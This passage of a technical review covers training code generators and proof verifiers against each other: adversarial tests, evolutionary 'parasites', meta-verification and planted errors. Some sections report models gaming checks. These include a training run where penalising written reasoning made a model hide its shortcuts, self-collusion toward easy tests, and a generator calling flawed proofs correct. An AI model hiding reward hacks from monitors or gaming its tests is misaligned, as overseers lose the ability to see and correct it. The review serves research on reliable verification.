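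To guard against some easy forms of agreement between code and tests, Lin and colleagues chose tests with varied outputs, which a program that always returned the same value couldn't pass, and tests that exercised different branches of the code. Sol-Ver is self-play in that one model fills both roles, but the roles aren't opposed, because the method doesn't reward a test for making the current program fail.

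The table shows the results after three rounds on MBPP and LiveCodeBench. The last two rows show the share of wrong programs that passed the model's tests.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs correct, MBPP | 38.60% | 41.00% |
| Programs correct, LiveCodeBench | 18.23% | 27.24% |
| Expected outputs correct, MBPP | 42.68% | 51.76% |
| Expected outputs correct, LiveCodeBench | 20.14% | 41.50% |
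| Wrong programs accepted, MBPP | 12.75% | 9.60% |
| Wrong programs accepted, LiveCodeBench | 20.76% | 18.63% |

Both the code and the tests improved without any reference solutions. Most of the gain in code came in the first round, which brought accuracy on LiveCodeBench to 25.97%. The next two rounds added only 1.3 points. The tests became much better at predicting correct outputs but only a little better at rejecting wrong programs, as one would expect if training rewards tests for agreeing with the code rather than for exposing its errors.

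Sol-Ver also began with a poor verifier. On MBPP, the untrained model wrote a correct program 38.6% of the time, but it wrote a set of tests that all matched the known solution only 18.6% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning and majority voting raised the figure for tests to 31.4%. Even then, using the tests to choose among the model's programs lowered accuracy to 35.0%. Sol-Ver still improved the model, perhaps because it trained only on problems where a program passed every test.

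CURE, from *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), falls between these methods and Code-A1. It trains one model to write both code and tests without reference solutions, but it needs some tests that are known to be correct. These tests identify which of the model's programs are right, and the results determine the rewards for the tests the model writes. CURE's 7- and 14-billion-parameter models became 5.3% more accurate at writing code.

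The trained test writer can then provide the reward for training another generator without any known tests, and this also improved coding performance. As with ATGen, it is unclear how far such a test writer can be trusted beyond the problems it trained on. Liang and colleagues propose freezing it and trying it on new tasks, with bugs from an independent source and programs from other model families. That would show whether it had learned to find bugs in general or only the kinds produced by the generator it trained against.

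## Why the pressure from adversarial tests fades

Once training on an adversarial test has taught the generator to pass it, the test no longer separates better programs from worse ones, and the test writer has to find a harder one. The harder test helps only if it is valid and the generator can sometimes pass it.

### When a test gives no signal

Suppose a share $q$ of the generator's answers to one problem pass, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The variance of the reward is $q(1-q)$, which is half the chance that two randomly chosen answers get different results. It peaks at $q = 0.5$ and falls to zero when all the answers pass or all fail.

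If each answer independently passes with probability $q$, the chance that all eight answers in a group get the same result is $q^8 + (1-q)^8$. Such a group gives GRPO no training signal.

| Share of answers that pass, $q$ | Variance | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 16.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 43.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 66.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 92.3% |

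A test writer that gets too far ahead of the generator wastes as much training as one that has fallen behind, because its tests are too hard. If only 5% of answers pass, 66% of groups again provide no signal.

These figures are for a single problem. A generator that passes half of its tests overall may pass every test on half of the problems and none on the rest, in which case no group provides a signal. Larger groups help. At $q = 0.95$, only 3.8% of groups of 64 agree completely, but the generator has to write eight times as many answers as for groups of 8.

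Rewarding the share of tests passed, as Code-A1 does, doesn't avoid the problem. A test that all eight programs pass adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's average.

### Tests that evolve

Researchers in evolutionary computing ran into this problem long before language models existed. Their programs imitate natural selection by scoring a population of candidate solutions, keeping the better ones, and recombining and mutating those to make the next generation. In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) used this method to look for short sorting networks.

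A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers at two positions if they are in the wrong order. A network for three numbers can compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s also sorts everything else, so eight tests are enough to check this one. Without its last comparison, the network still passes seven of the eight tests and fails only on 1, 1, 0, which it turns into 1, 0, 1.

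Hillis evolved networks to sort 16 numbers, a task for which the best known network, from 1969, needed 60 comparisons. Checking a network completely takes 65,536 tests, so he scored each one on a random sample. The best network he evolved this way needed 65 comparisons, no better than a method published in 1962. After the first few generations, almost all the networks passed most of the tests, so the scores hardly distinguished between them.

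Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each member of a second population, the "parasites", was a set of 10 to 20 inputs, and it scored a point for every input that its opposing network failed to sort. When an imperfect design became common, parasites that exposed its flaw multiplied and the design lost its advantage. The best network had 61 comparisons. Hillis reports that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he gives no averages, so the figures of 65 and 61 describe the best networks found, not typical ones.

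Hillis also did not have to deal with wrong expected outputs, as test writers for code do. The correct output of a sort is the input in order, which any computer can work out, so a parasite could never score because its expected output was wrong.

### When one side wins everything

Later work found several ways for such contests to go wrong. The one closest to the variance calculation is disengagement, in which one population beats the other so completely that all its members get the maximum score and all their opponents get the minimum. Selection then can't favor any member of either population over another. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) point out in *Caring versus Sharing* that mutation still continues, so good solutions tend to decay.

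They showed this with strings of 100 zeros and ones, where the string with more ones wins. Both populations began with all zeros. The parasites had a built-in advantage because their mutations produced a one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for their opponents, the hosts. In a typical run, the populations disengaged for about 250 generations and drifted back to the levels that mutation alone produces, around 75 ones for the parasites and 50 for the hosts.

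Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy is to stop rewarding parasites for total victory. Let $x$ be a parasite's number of wins divided by that of the most successful parasite in its generation. Its fitness is

$$f(x,\lambda) = \frac{2x}{\lambda} - \frac{x^2}{\lambda^2},$$

which peaks at $x = \lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, more wins are always better. With $\lambda = 0.75$, the fittest parasite wins three quarters as often as the most successful one, which itself gets only 0.89, the same as a parasite that wins half as often. When Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run with the same random numbers and switched to $\lambda = 0.75$ at generation 250, the long disengagement didn't happen.

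At $\lambda = 0.5$ the formula becomes $4x(1-x)$. If the parasites are tests, and every program fails the hardest test, $x$ is the share of programs that fail and the fitness is four times the reward variance. Rewarding a test writer for the variance its tests produce is therefore the mildest setting that Cartlidge and Bullock tried. They warn that lowering $\lambda$ can leave both populations stuck at a mediocre level. One possible reason, for programming tests, is that the most useful test late in training may catch a rare bug in one program out of 20. That test would score 0.19, while a test that half the programs fail would score 1.

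Cartlidge's thesis, *Rules of Engagement* (2004), also applied the remedy to sorting networks. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) later adjusted the setting automatically as the balance between the two sides changed.

In language-model training, a group with equal scores produces no update, so the drift is less direct. But updates from other problems still change the same parameters, and a skill could decay if no test exercises it. Code-A1 gives its test writer the most credit for difficulty when a program fails every test, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. Its reference solution guarantees that a correct program can pass, but the current generator may never produce one. EvolveCoder requires at least one program in each group of five to pass a new test and at least one to fail it, which is closer to what Cartlidge and Bullock intended.

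### Old weaknesses and odd opponents

Contests can also cycle. In another of Cartlidge and Bullock's experiments, hosts evolved to match the digits of parasites, which evolved to avoid a match. As the hosts acquired more ones, the parasites acquired more zeros. The hosts followed, and the parasites moved back toward ones. Something similar could happen with the `largest` function if the test writer concentrates on negative lists until the generator handles them, then moves on to empty lists. Once the tests no longer include negative lists, the original bug can return.

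The standard remedy is to keep old opponents. Rosin and Belew's "hall of fame", from 1997, made new candidates compete against the best opponents of earlier generations as well as current ones. Code-A1's store of failed tests has the same purpose, and removing it lowered the generator's accuracy. But Code-A1 deletes a test once the generator has passed it often enough, so a bug can come back after its test is deleted. Keeping every test would prevent that, but it would mean running a growing number of tests that usually provide no signal.

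A third danger is that the opponents come to exploit odd weaknesses instead of getting better overall. Cartlidge gives the example of two evolving populations of tennis players. If one side has slow reactions, the other learns to hit the ball harder and harder, neglects accuracy and stamina, and ends up helpless against an ordinary all-round player. For `largest`, a program that starts its maximum at −1,000 can be caught by a test with only numbers below −1,000. The next program might start at −1,000,000, and the one after that at −1,000,000,000. All of these tests are valid, but the generator learns less and less from them about anything a user would need.

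Making tests share rewards can keep them varied. Each defeated program is worth one point, split equally among the tests that defeat it. Suppose nine tests with negative lists all defeat the same nine programs, and a tenth test, with a one-element list, defeats a tenth program. Counting victories gives each of the nine tests 9 points and the tenth only 1. With sharing, all ten tests get 1 point, so the unusual test survives.

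However, sharing doesn't account for why a test is unusual. A bizarre input can be the only one to catch a program because nobody would use it. Sharing doesn't prevent disengagement either. Cartlidge and Bullock note that Juillé and Pollack, who evolved rules for a pattern-classification task, had to limit the difficulty of their test cases even though they already shared rewards.

### Invalid tests and easy tests

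Hillis's parasites could not be wrong, but a language model's tests can. As the generator improves, a growing share of the tests it fails will be invalid, even if the test writer makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose 10% of new tests are invalid and every program fails those. If a valid test exposes a bug with probability $b$, the invalid share of all failed tests is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,b}.$$

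When half of the valid tests expose a bug, 18% of the failed tests are invalid. That share rises to 69% when only 5% of valid tests expose a bug, and to 92% when 1% do. In the last two cases, a test writer rewarded only for making programs fail would earn most of its reward from invalid tests.

The test writer's error rate is also likely to rise, because outputs are harder to predict for the unusual inputs that expose bugs, as Li and colleagues found with ATGen. A reference solution fixes both problems, but it exists only where somebody has already solved the task. An improving generator most needs the hardest new tasks, which are the least likely to have one.

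The opposite failure is tacit cooperation, which Wang and colleagues call self-collusion: one model plays both sides and its tests become too easy. Take Code-A1's rewards before its store has any tests for a problem, and let $P$ be the share of tests passed and $V$ the share that are valid. The generator earns $P$, and the test writer earns $\tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-P)$. If one model collected both rewards, its total would be

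$$P + \tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-P) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}P.$$

The total rises with $P$. Valid tests that the program passes earn 1.5, while valid tests that expose it earn only 1.0.

Using separate models, as in Code-A1, removes the incentive to write easy tests. So does training a single model and crediting each output only with the reward for its own role. The single model can still have blind spots, however. If it fails to account for negative numbers when writing code, it may also leave them out of its tests. Code-A1's two models may share blind spots too, because they start as copies of the same model.

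### When the verifier is perfect

Fading tests only partly explain why self-training slows down. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, eliminated the verifier's errors. The model saw two input-output examples and had to write a short program that transforms text such as names, dates and email addresses. A program counted as correct if it also gave exactly the right output on hidden examples.

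Strozzi started with a version of Qwen3-4B adapted to this task. In each round, the model attempted new problems, and Strozzi trained the next version on the correct programs. Strozzi measured the share of 200 test problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts. Averaged over four training runs, this share rose by 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On a harder set of problems, it rose by 5.1 points and then 2.8.

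Two rounds are too few to establish a long-term trend, and on the easier set one of the four runs got worse in the second round. More attempts per problem make the pattern clearer. The table shows one of the runs.

| | Easier set, 8 attempts | Easier set, 64 attempts | Harder set, 8 attempts | Harder set, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

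In all four runs, the trained model solved more problems than the starting model with eight attempts, but fewer with 64. Training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but the model lost some of the rarer ones.

The verifier made no mistakes, so it can't be the cause. The loop learns only from correct programs that the model already produces, so problems the model never solves add nothing. The new problems also came from the same random process each time, so they never became harder. The experiment can't separate the effect of this fixed source of problems from that of the training method, which imitates past successes. Strozzi notes that ProRL, a study that used much longer reinforcement learning on varied tasks, produced models that solved problems their starting models had always failed.

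A second model also had fewer chances to help as the generator improved. Strozzi trained a critic to choose among programs that fitted both visible examples. When those programs disagreed on the hidden examples, the choice was correct 92.5% of the time with the critic and 53.3% without it. But the programs disagreed less often as training went on.

### When the model supplies its own answers

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a faulty verifier hurts performance on the same problems. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model must work out who is who from what each person says, and puzzles with more people are harder.

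Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution several times. Training then made the solutions it usually accepted more likely than those it usually rejected. The first stage of training used puzzles with two or three people, and the second used puzzles with four or five. In some runs, Qi and colleagues replaced the model's verdicts with the true answers in one or both stages. They tested the trained models on puzzles with two to eight people.

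| Verdicts in first stage | Verdicts in second stage | All test puzzles | Puzzles with 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No training) | (No training) | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| Model's own | Model's own | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| True answers | Model's own | 48.0% | 22.9% |
| Model's own | True answers | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| True answers | True answers | 53.3% | 28.2% |

Self-training reached 44.8%, which was more than half of the possible gain but 8.5 points behind training with the true answers. The gap may be larger in practice, because 44.8% was the best result from four settings for how consistent the model's verdicts had to be. The other three gave 40.1% to 43.7%, and a developer without true answers would not know which setting to choose.

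Using true answers in the second stage closed the gap even when the first stage had used the model's own verdicts, so the verifier's early mistakes did no lasting harm here. But even with true answers throughout, the model solved fewer than a third of the puzzles with six to eight people, so the verifier was not the only limit on performance.

A larger model, Gemma 3 12B, came closer to matching the results of training with true answers. It criticised and revised its own solutions, and training on the revisions raised its accuracy from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training with true answers. The training with true answers lasted only one round, though. A second round raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.6% to 53.3%, so the larger model might also have gained from another.

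Improvements were smaller on ordinary mathematics. After training on its own verdicts about more open-ended problems, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points on the benchmark MATH500 and nothing on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't tell plausible but flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, but they couldn't confirm this because many of the training problems had no answers that a program could check.

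### Can an agent outgrow its test?

In July 2026, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues at the University of Cambridge argued that the test used to score a self-improving agent limits how good the agent can become. The improvement loop keeps whatever scores higher, so it has no basis for choosing between candidates that all score about the same. In the group's experiments, a long search with a fixed verifier stalled.

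*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that changes the verifier during the search. The system edits the code of agents built around a language model, but not the model's parameters. One verifier scores every agent for a while, as the search produces rival verifiers and tests them on examples with known answers. If a rival does reliably better, it replaces the current verifier, and the system discards the scores that depended on the old one.

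One experiment ran two searches for better agents on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The baseline search scored agents only with the benchmark's tests, while the other added a code reviewer that evolved along with the agents. The two did equally well at first, but then the search without a reviewer stopped finding better agents. Its best agent solved 75.0% of the tasks set aside for the final evaluation, compared with 82.1% for the best agent from the search with a reviewer.

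This supports adding a second source of feedback, but it doesn't fit the claim that the test sets a ceiling. Both final scores came from the benchmark's own tests, so those tests could still give a better agent a higher score after the first search had stalled. That search had trouble finding improvements, and the reviewer seems to have helped guide it towards them.

Another experiment changed the problems rather than the verifier. An agent wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the final evaluation tested whether those functions could also teach it to jump. When the system put growing obstacles in the robot's path, all five searches for reward functions produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without obstacles. Ten searches is a small sample, but the result suggests that harder problems can help even without a new verifier.

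The argument holds better for tasks without reliable tests. The group's paper reviewers accepted machine-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human ones. When a new reviewer took over, the system kept the machine-written papers that the old one had accepted, much like a hall of fame, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. Rejecting everything would have lowered a reviewer's score on papers with known decisions, so the search settled on reviewers that were about equally strict with machine-written and human papers. This method treats every machine-written paper in the collection as wrongly accepted, which will become harder to justify as the papers improve. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the known answers keep the verifiers from drifting but limit them to what those answers can measure.

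### Pressure to hide shortcuts

Selective pressure can also stay strong but favour the wrong behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

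This can happen in GRPO. Suppose all eight answers in a group use the same shortcut and pass, but four mention it in their reasoning and get a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. The four that don't mention it then get an advantage of +1, and the four that do get −1. A smaller penalty would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Correct and wrong answers also get +1 and −1 when half the group is correct. The update therefore favours not mentioning the shortcut as strongly as it would favour correctness in that case, and it does nothing to discourage using the shortcut.

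Anyone who judged that run only by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The Qwen Team's monitor instead looks for shortcuts in the agent's actions, which are harder for the agent to leave out than a sentence of reasoning.

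## Retraining a verifier on the errors it misses

Running a program shows whether it passes a test, but checking a written proof means reading it. Training produces far more proofs than people can read, so the verifier is usually another language model. It can learn from its mistakes if someone collects the wrong proofs it accepted, labels them as wrong and trains it on them.

Labelling the wrong proofs a verifier accepts is the difficult part of retraining it, because the verifier can't tell them apart from the correct proofs it accepts. If it accepts 1,000 proofs and 50 are wrong, an expert who takes an hour per proof needs about 20 hours to find each mistake. If the verifier improves until only 5 of the 1,000 are wrong, each mistake takes about 200 hours to find.

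### Paying people to fool the verifier

In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to find such mistakes faster by having people build adversarial examples, meaning inputs that the current verifier wrongly accepts. A language model was given three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a small classifier was meant to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. With a strict threshold, the classifier missed an injury in about 0.003% of continuations. Finding one miss by random sampling would have meant labelling around 30,000 continuations, for about $10,000. Contractors using a rewriting tool could construct one in 13 minutes, for about $8.

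After Redwood trained the classifier on several thousand adversarial examples, the contractors needed 26 minutes. Most attacks designed for earlier classifiers failed against later ones, but most attacks designed for later classifiers also worked on earlier ones. This suggests the training fixed weaknesses without creating many new ones. The miss rate on ordinary continuations barely changed, at 0.002% with wide error bars, probably because the adversarial examples differed so much from ordinary text. Redwood later said its first account of the project had been too positive.

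Doubling the time an attack takes is a modest gain, especially if the attacker is a generator that makes thousands of attempts during training. The labels were also easy to produce, because anyone can tell whether a character in a story gets hurt. Labeling proofs is harder because it takes an expert to find a subtle gap.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its verifier

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started with expert labels and later replaced them with automatic ones. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had a language model write candidate proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs on three levels:

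- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score $s'$. If the expert's score is $s$, the verifier earns

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided that its answer follows the required format. For a proof that the expert scored 0, it earns 1 for a score of 0, half as much for 0.5, and nothing for 1.

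This reward depends only on the score, so the verifier can invent faults and still earn it. Suppose a problem asks for all numbers with $x^2 = 3x$, and a solution divides both sides by $x$ and concludes that $x = 3$. Dividing by $x$ loses the root $x = 0$, so the expert gives the solution a score of 0. The verifier earns the full reward for also giving it 0, whether its analysis identifies the lost root or cites an arithmetic slip that isn't there.

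The remedy is meta-verification, which checks whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. Experts graded a sample of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. The verifier's reward became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade for the analysis. If that grade is 0 for the invented slip, the second analysis now earns nothing.

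Meta-verification made the verifier's reasons more trustworthy, raising the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier both rewarded and measured this improvement, so expert grades would have been stronger evidence.

### Training the generator to admit its faults

The generator is trained on the verifier's scores. At first, when Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

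$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z.$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is high when the generator's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the faults the generator reports are real.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores it 1, with a sound analysis | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Scores it 0.5 and names the real fault | 0.62 |
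| 0 | Scores it 0 and names the real fault | 0.24 |
| 0 | Scores it 1 | 0.00 |

The generator earns more reward for admitting a fault in its proof than for hiding it, and still more for fixing it. But the reward measures agreement with the verifier, so a flawed proof that the verifier scores 1 earns the full 1.00 if the generator also calls it correct.

### Labelling proofs without experts

As the generator improved, it wrote flawed proofs that the verifier often missed on a single reading. Shao and colleagues used two observations to label these automatically. Reading a proof more times makes it more likely that at least one reading finds the fault, and confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it. The procedure has three steps:

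1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the system runs $m$ meta-checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives the meta-checks, it gets a 1. Otherwise, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

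In an invented example with $n = 8$, $m = 5$ and $k = 2$, six analyses score a proof as perfect and two give it 0 because of the same gap. If at least three of the five meta-checks confirm each report, the label is 0. A majority vote among the analyses would have labelled the proof correct. Training on the new label teaches the verifier to find this kind of fault more often than in two readings out of eight.

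This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figures. The most damaging mistake would be for all $n$ analyses to miss a flaw, because the proof would then be labelled 1 and the verifier would learn to accept that kind of flaw.

### What repeated checking can and cannot find

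Suppose a verifier spots a certain flaw 20% of the time and each reading is independent. If it reads the solution eight times, the probability that it misses the flaw every time is $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$, so it has an 83% chance of catching the flaw at least once. With 64 readings, the probability that it misses the flaw every time is less than one in a million.

With $k = 2$, the labelling rule requires at least two readings to catch the flaw. Even if the meta-checks never err, eight readings give the flawed proof the right label only 50% of the time. There is a 34% chance that exactly one reading catches the flaw, and the system then sets the proof aside. There is a 17% chance that none does, and the system then labels the proof correct.

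Independent readings can't find a flaw that the verifier never recognises. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, gives a formula for this case. Let $c$ be the share of flaws in the verifier's blind spot and $s$ the chance of catching any other flaw in one reading. After $m$ readings, the share of flaws missed is

$$c + (1-c)(1-s)^m.$$

The table uses $s = 0.2$.

| Readings | Flaws missed, no blind spot | Flaws missed, 10% in blind spot |
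|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 82% |
| 8 | 17% | 25% |
| 16 | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| 64 | Below 0.0001% | 10% |

If a verifier has a 10% blind spot, neither repeated readings nor more copies of the same verifier can bring the share of errors it misses below 10%. Gutiérrez concludes that only something new can lower that share, such as different evidence, human expertise, independent training data or a formal check.

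The generator may also be especially likely to make the errors that the verifier misses. In DeepSeekMath-V2, each generator starts as a copy of the current verifier. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accept more wrong answers when those answers resemble the verifiers' own.

Repeated checking also produces false alarms. If each reading wrongly faults a correct proof 2% of the time, and a proof must pass every reading, the verifier rejects 15% of correct proofs after eight readings and 73% after 64. Meta-verification can dismiss many of these false alarms, which makes repeated checking more practical.

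### Results judged by experts and by the verifier

Some of DeepSeekMath-V2's results were scored by its own verifier. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, the verifier scored the model's proofs higher than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. On harder problems, the verifier's scores also rose when the generator revised its proofs repeatedly. The comparison with other companies' models favours DeepSeek's generator, because it was trained to score well with this verifier and the others were not.

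Mathematicians judged the contest results. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

| Contest | Result | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | 73.8% |
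| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12 solved, minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The system scored 118 out of 120 on that Putnam, and the best human score was 90. The proofs that experts judged fully correct had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the system usually identified the real faults in its own proof. This is good evidence that the verifier was still useful after the generator had trained against it, but 24 problems are too few to estimate how often flawed proofs would pass all 64 checks.

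*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) gives a reason to test verifiers in more than one way. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved a verifier's scores on proofs, but on problems with known final answers, its acceptances were no more likely to be right than before. They suspect that such models often reward style or procedure rather than valid mathematics.

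Later systems kept the general design and concentrated on accepting fewer wrong proofs. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier with several layers of checks, designed to keep the false positive rate low. MiniMax, the Chinese company that built the system, also trained the model to rewrite proofs in response to critiques, treating this repair as a separate skill. The system then merges generation, verification and repair into one model, searches over many candidate proofs and picks a winner by tournament. It scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO, the same share of points as DeepSeekMath-V2, and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

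*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also uses a meta-verifier to reward the verifier, but bases the reward on how closely the verifier's analysis agrees with an expert's. The verifier reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it judges the proof correct every time. It outperformed GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs. Like any verifier that relies on repetition, it would still accept a proof whose flaws it cannot detect in any reading.

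### Planting errors for the verifier to find

Another way to get labels is to insert errors deliberately. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against each other. One copy, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step in a solution to contain an error. The other, the critic, reads the solution up to that point and judges whether the latest step is correct. Prover-verifier games are similar contests over whole solutions.

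The sneaky generator can fail to produce a real error, so a third model tests the altered step. Suppose a correct solution goes from $3x + 6 = 21$ to $3x = 15$, and the sneaky generator changes the second equation to $3x = 27$. The third model finishes the solution several times from each version. The system keeps the altered step only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does.

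When the critic catches a valid planted error, it earns 1 and the sneaky generator earns −1. When the critic misses the error, the rewards are reversed. The sneaky generator also loses if its change fails the test, so it can't win with a harmless rewording. The critic also trains on correct steps, since otherwise it could win by rejecting everything.

The critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench and from 71.0% to 75.8% on PRM800K, two collections of solutions in which people have marked the errors. Models made these errors by accident, so training on planted errors carried over to natural ones.

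Chen, Zhang and colleagues also had to keep the sneaky generator and the critic evenly matched. The first generator was weaker than the first critic, and the gap was even wider after one round of training, so they ran the improved generator against the old critic to produce data for the next round. The imbalance was a mild form of the disengagement that Cartlidge and Bullock studied, in which one side wins so often that neither learns much.

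The test for real errors works only on problems with known answers, and it measures whether a step prevents the third model from reaching the right answer, not whether the step is false. It therefore discards errors that the third model sometimes corrects, and errors that make a proof invalid without changing the final answer. Those may be the errors that matter most in proofs. The method also used human-labelled steps from PRM800K to prepare both models for the contest.

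### Learning from a verifier that has the solution

A model that can't find a mistake on its own may find it by comparing the answer with a correct solution. In the example with $x^2 = 3x$, a reference solution ending in "$x = 0$ or $x = 3$" prompts the verifier to look for the step that lost $x = 0$. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) use this advantage to train a verifier to find mistakes without the reference.

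The same model serves as both teacher and student. The student reads a problem and an attempted solution, then writes a verdict and feedback. The teacher also has the reference solution, and training moves the student's word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's. This training uses text the student wrote, so the student learns what the teacher would have written at the points the student reaches. When Wu and Raghunathan instead had the student imitate feedback written by the teacher, the results didn't improve. They also reward the student for correct verdicts.

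In the test of the verifier, Qwen3-8B attempted each problem, got feedback and revised its answer for up to 20 rounds. The "hard" science problems below are those the model solves less than 20% of the time, and the "hardest" are those it never solved in preliminary attempts.

| Method | Hardest science problems | Hard science problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| With untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
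| With trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The gains were smaller in mathematics. Accuracy on hard problems was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On the hardest problems, accuracy with the trained verifier was 5.5%, about double that with the untrained one. The comparison with the much larger Qwen3-235B is also less impressive than it looks, because the smaller model could revise many times and the larger one had a single attempt.

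Wu and Raghunathan also tried meta-verification and found little effect. However, they used GPT-5.2 because they didn't have DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which was trained on expert grades, so their result is only weak evidence about how well the original method works.

The generator was then trained inside the loop, with the verifier frozen. It earned reward only if its final answer was correct, so it gained no reward by fooling the verifier. Further ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping, but this training raised the generator's accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 36.7% to 47.7%, measured on the first attempt without any feedback.

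Much of this gain didn't depend on reference solutions. The next table combines the hard and hardest mathematics problems.

| Generator training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Feedback from the generator itself | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Feedback from the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from practice at revising in response to feedback. Better feedback adds 1.4 points on the first attempt and 3.9 points after 20 rounds. Even the version without reference solutions used known final answers for its reward.

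Training the verifier requires reference solutions, although using it does not. New research problems have no reference solutions, so the method could help with them only if the verifier's skill carries over from solved problems. Wu and Raghunathan trained the generator against the verifier for only one round, which doesn't test whether repeating the process would keep the verifier ahead of the generator.

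### When the majority is the verifier

When there are no experts, planted errors or reference solutions, a model's most common answer can substitute for the correct one. Shafayat and colleagues used such answers for self-training. With two of their three training sets, accuracy peaked at about the same level as with training on true answers. With the third, a set of harder competition problems, it reached about 75% of that level before the collapse described earlier, in which the model gave almost every problem the same answer. They suggest stopping before the collapse, but choosing the moment reliably takes a small set of problems with known answers.

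In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain why rewarding a model's most common answer does little harm at first when that answer is wrong, but more later. Suppose the correct answer is 7 and the model makes 32 attempts. Five give 12, three give 7, and the other 24 give scattered wrong answers. The five 12s are wrongly rewarded and the three 7s wrongly earn nothing, but the 24 scattered answers correctly earn nothing, so 75% of the rewards are right. After more training, 30 attempts might give 12 and two give 7, which would make every reward wrong.

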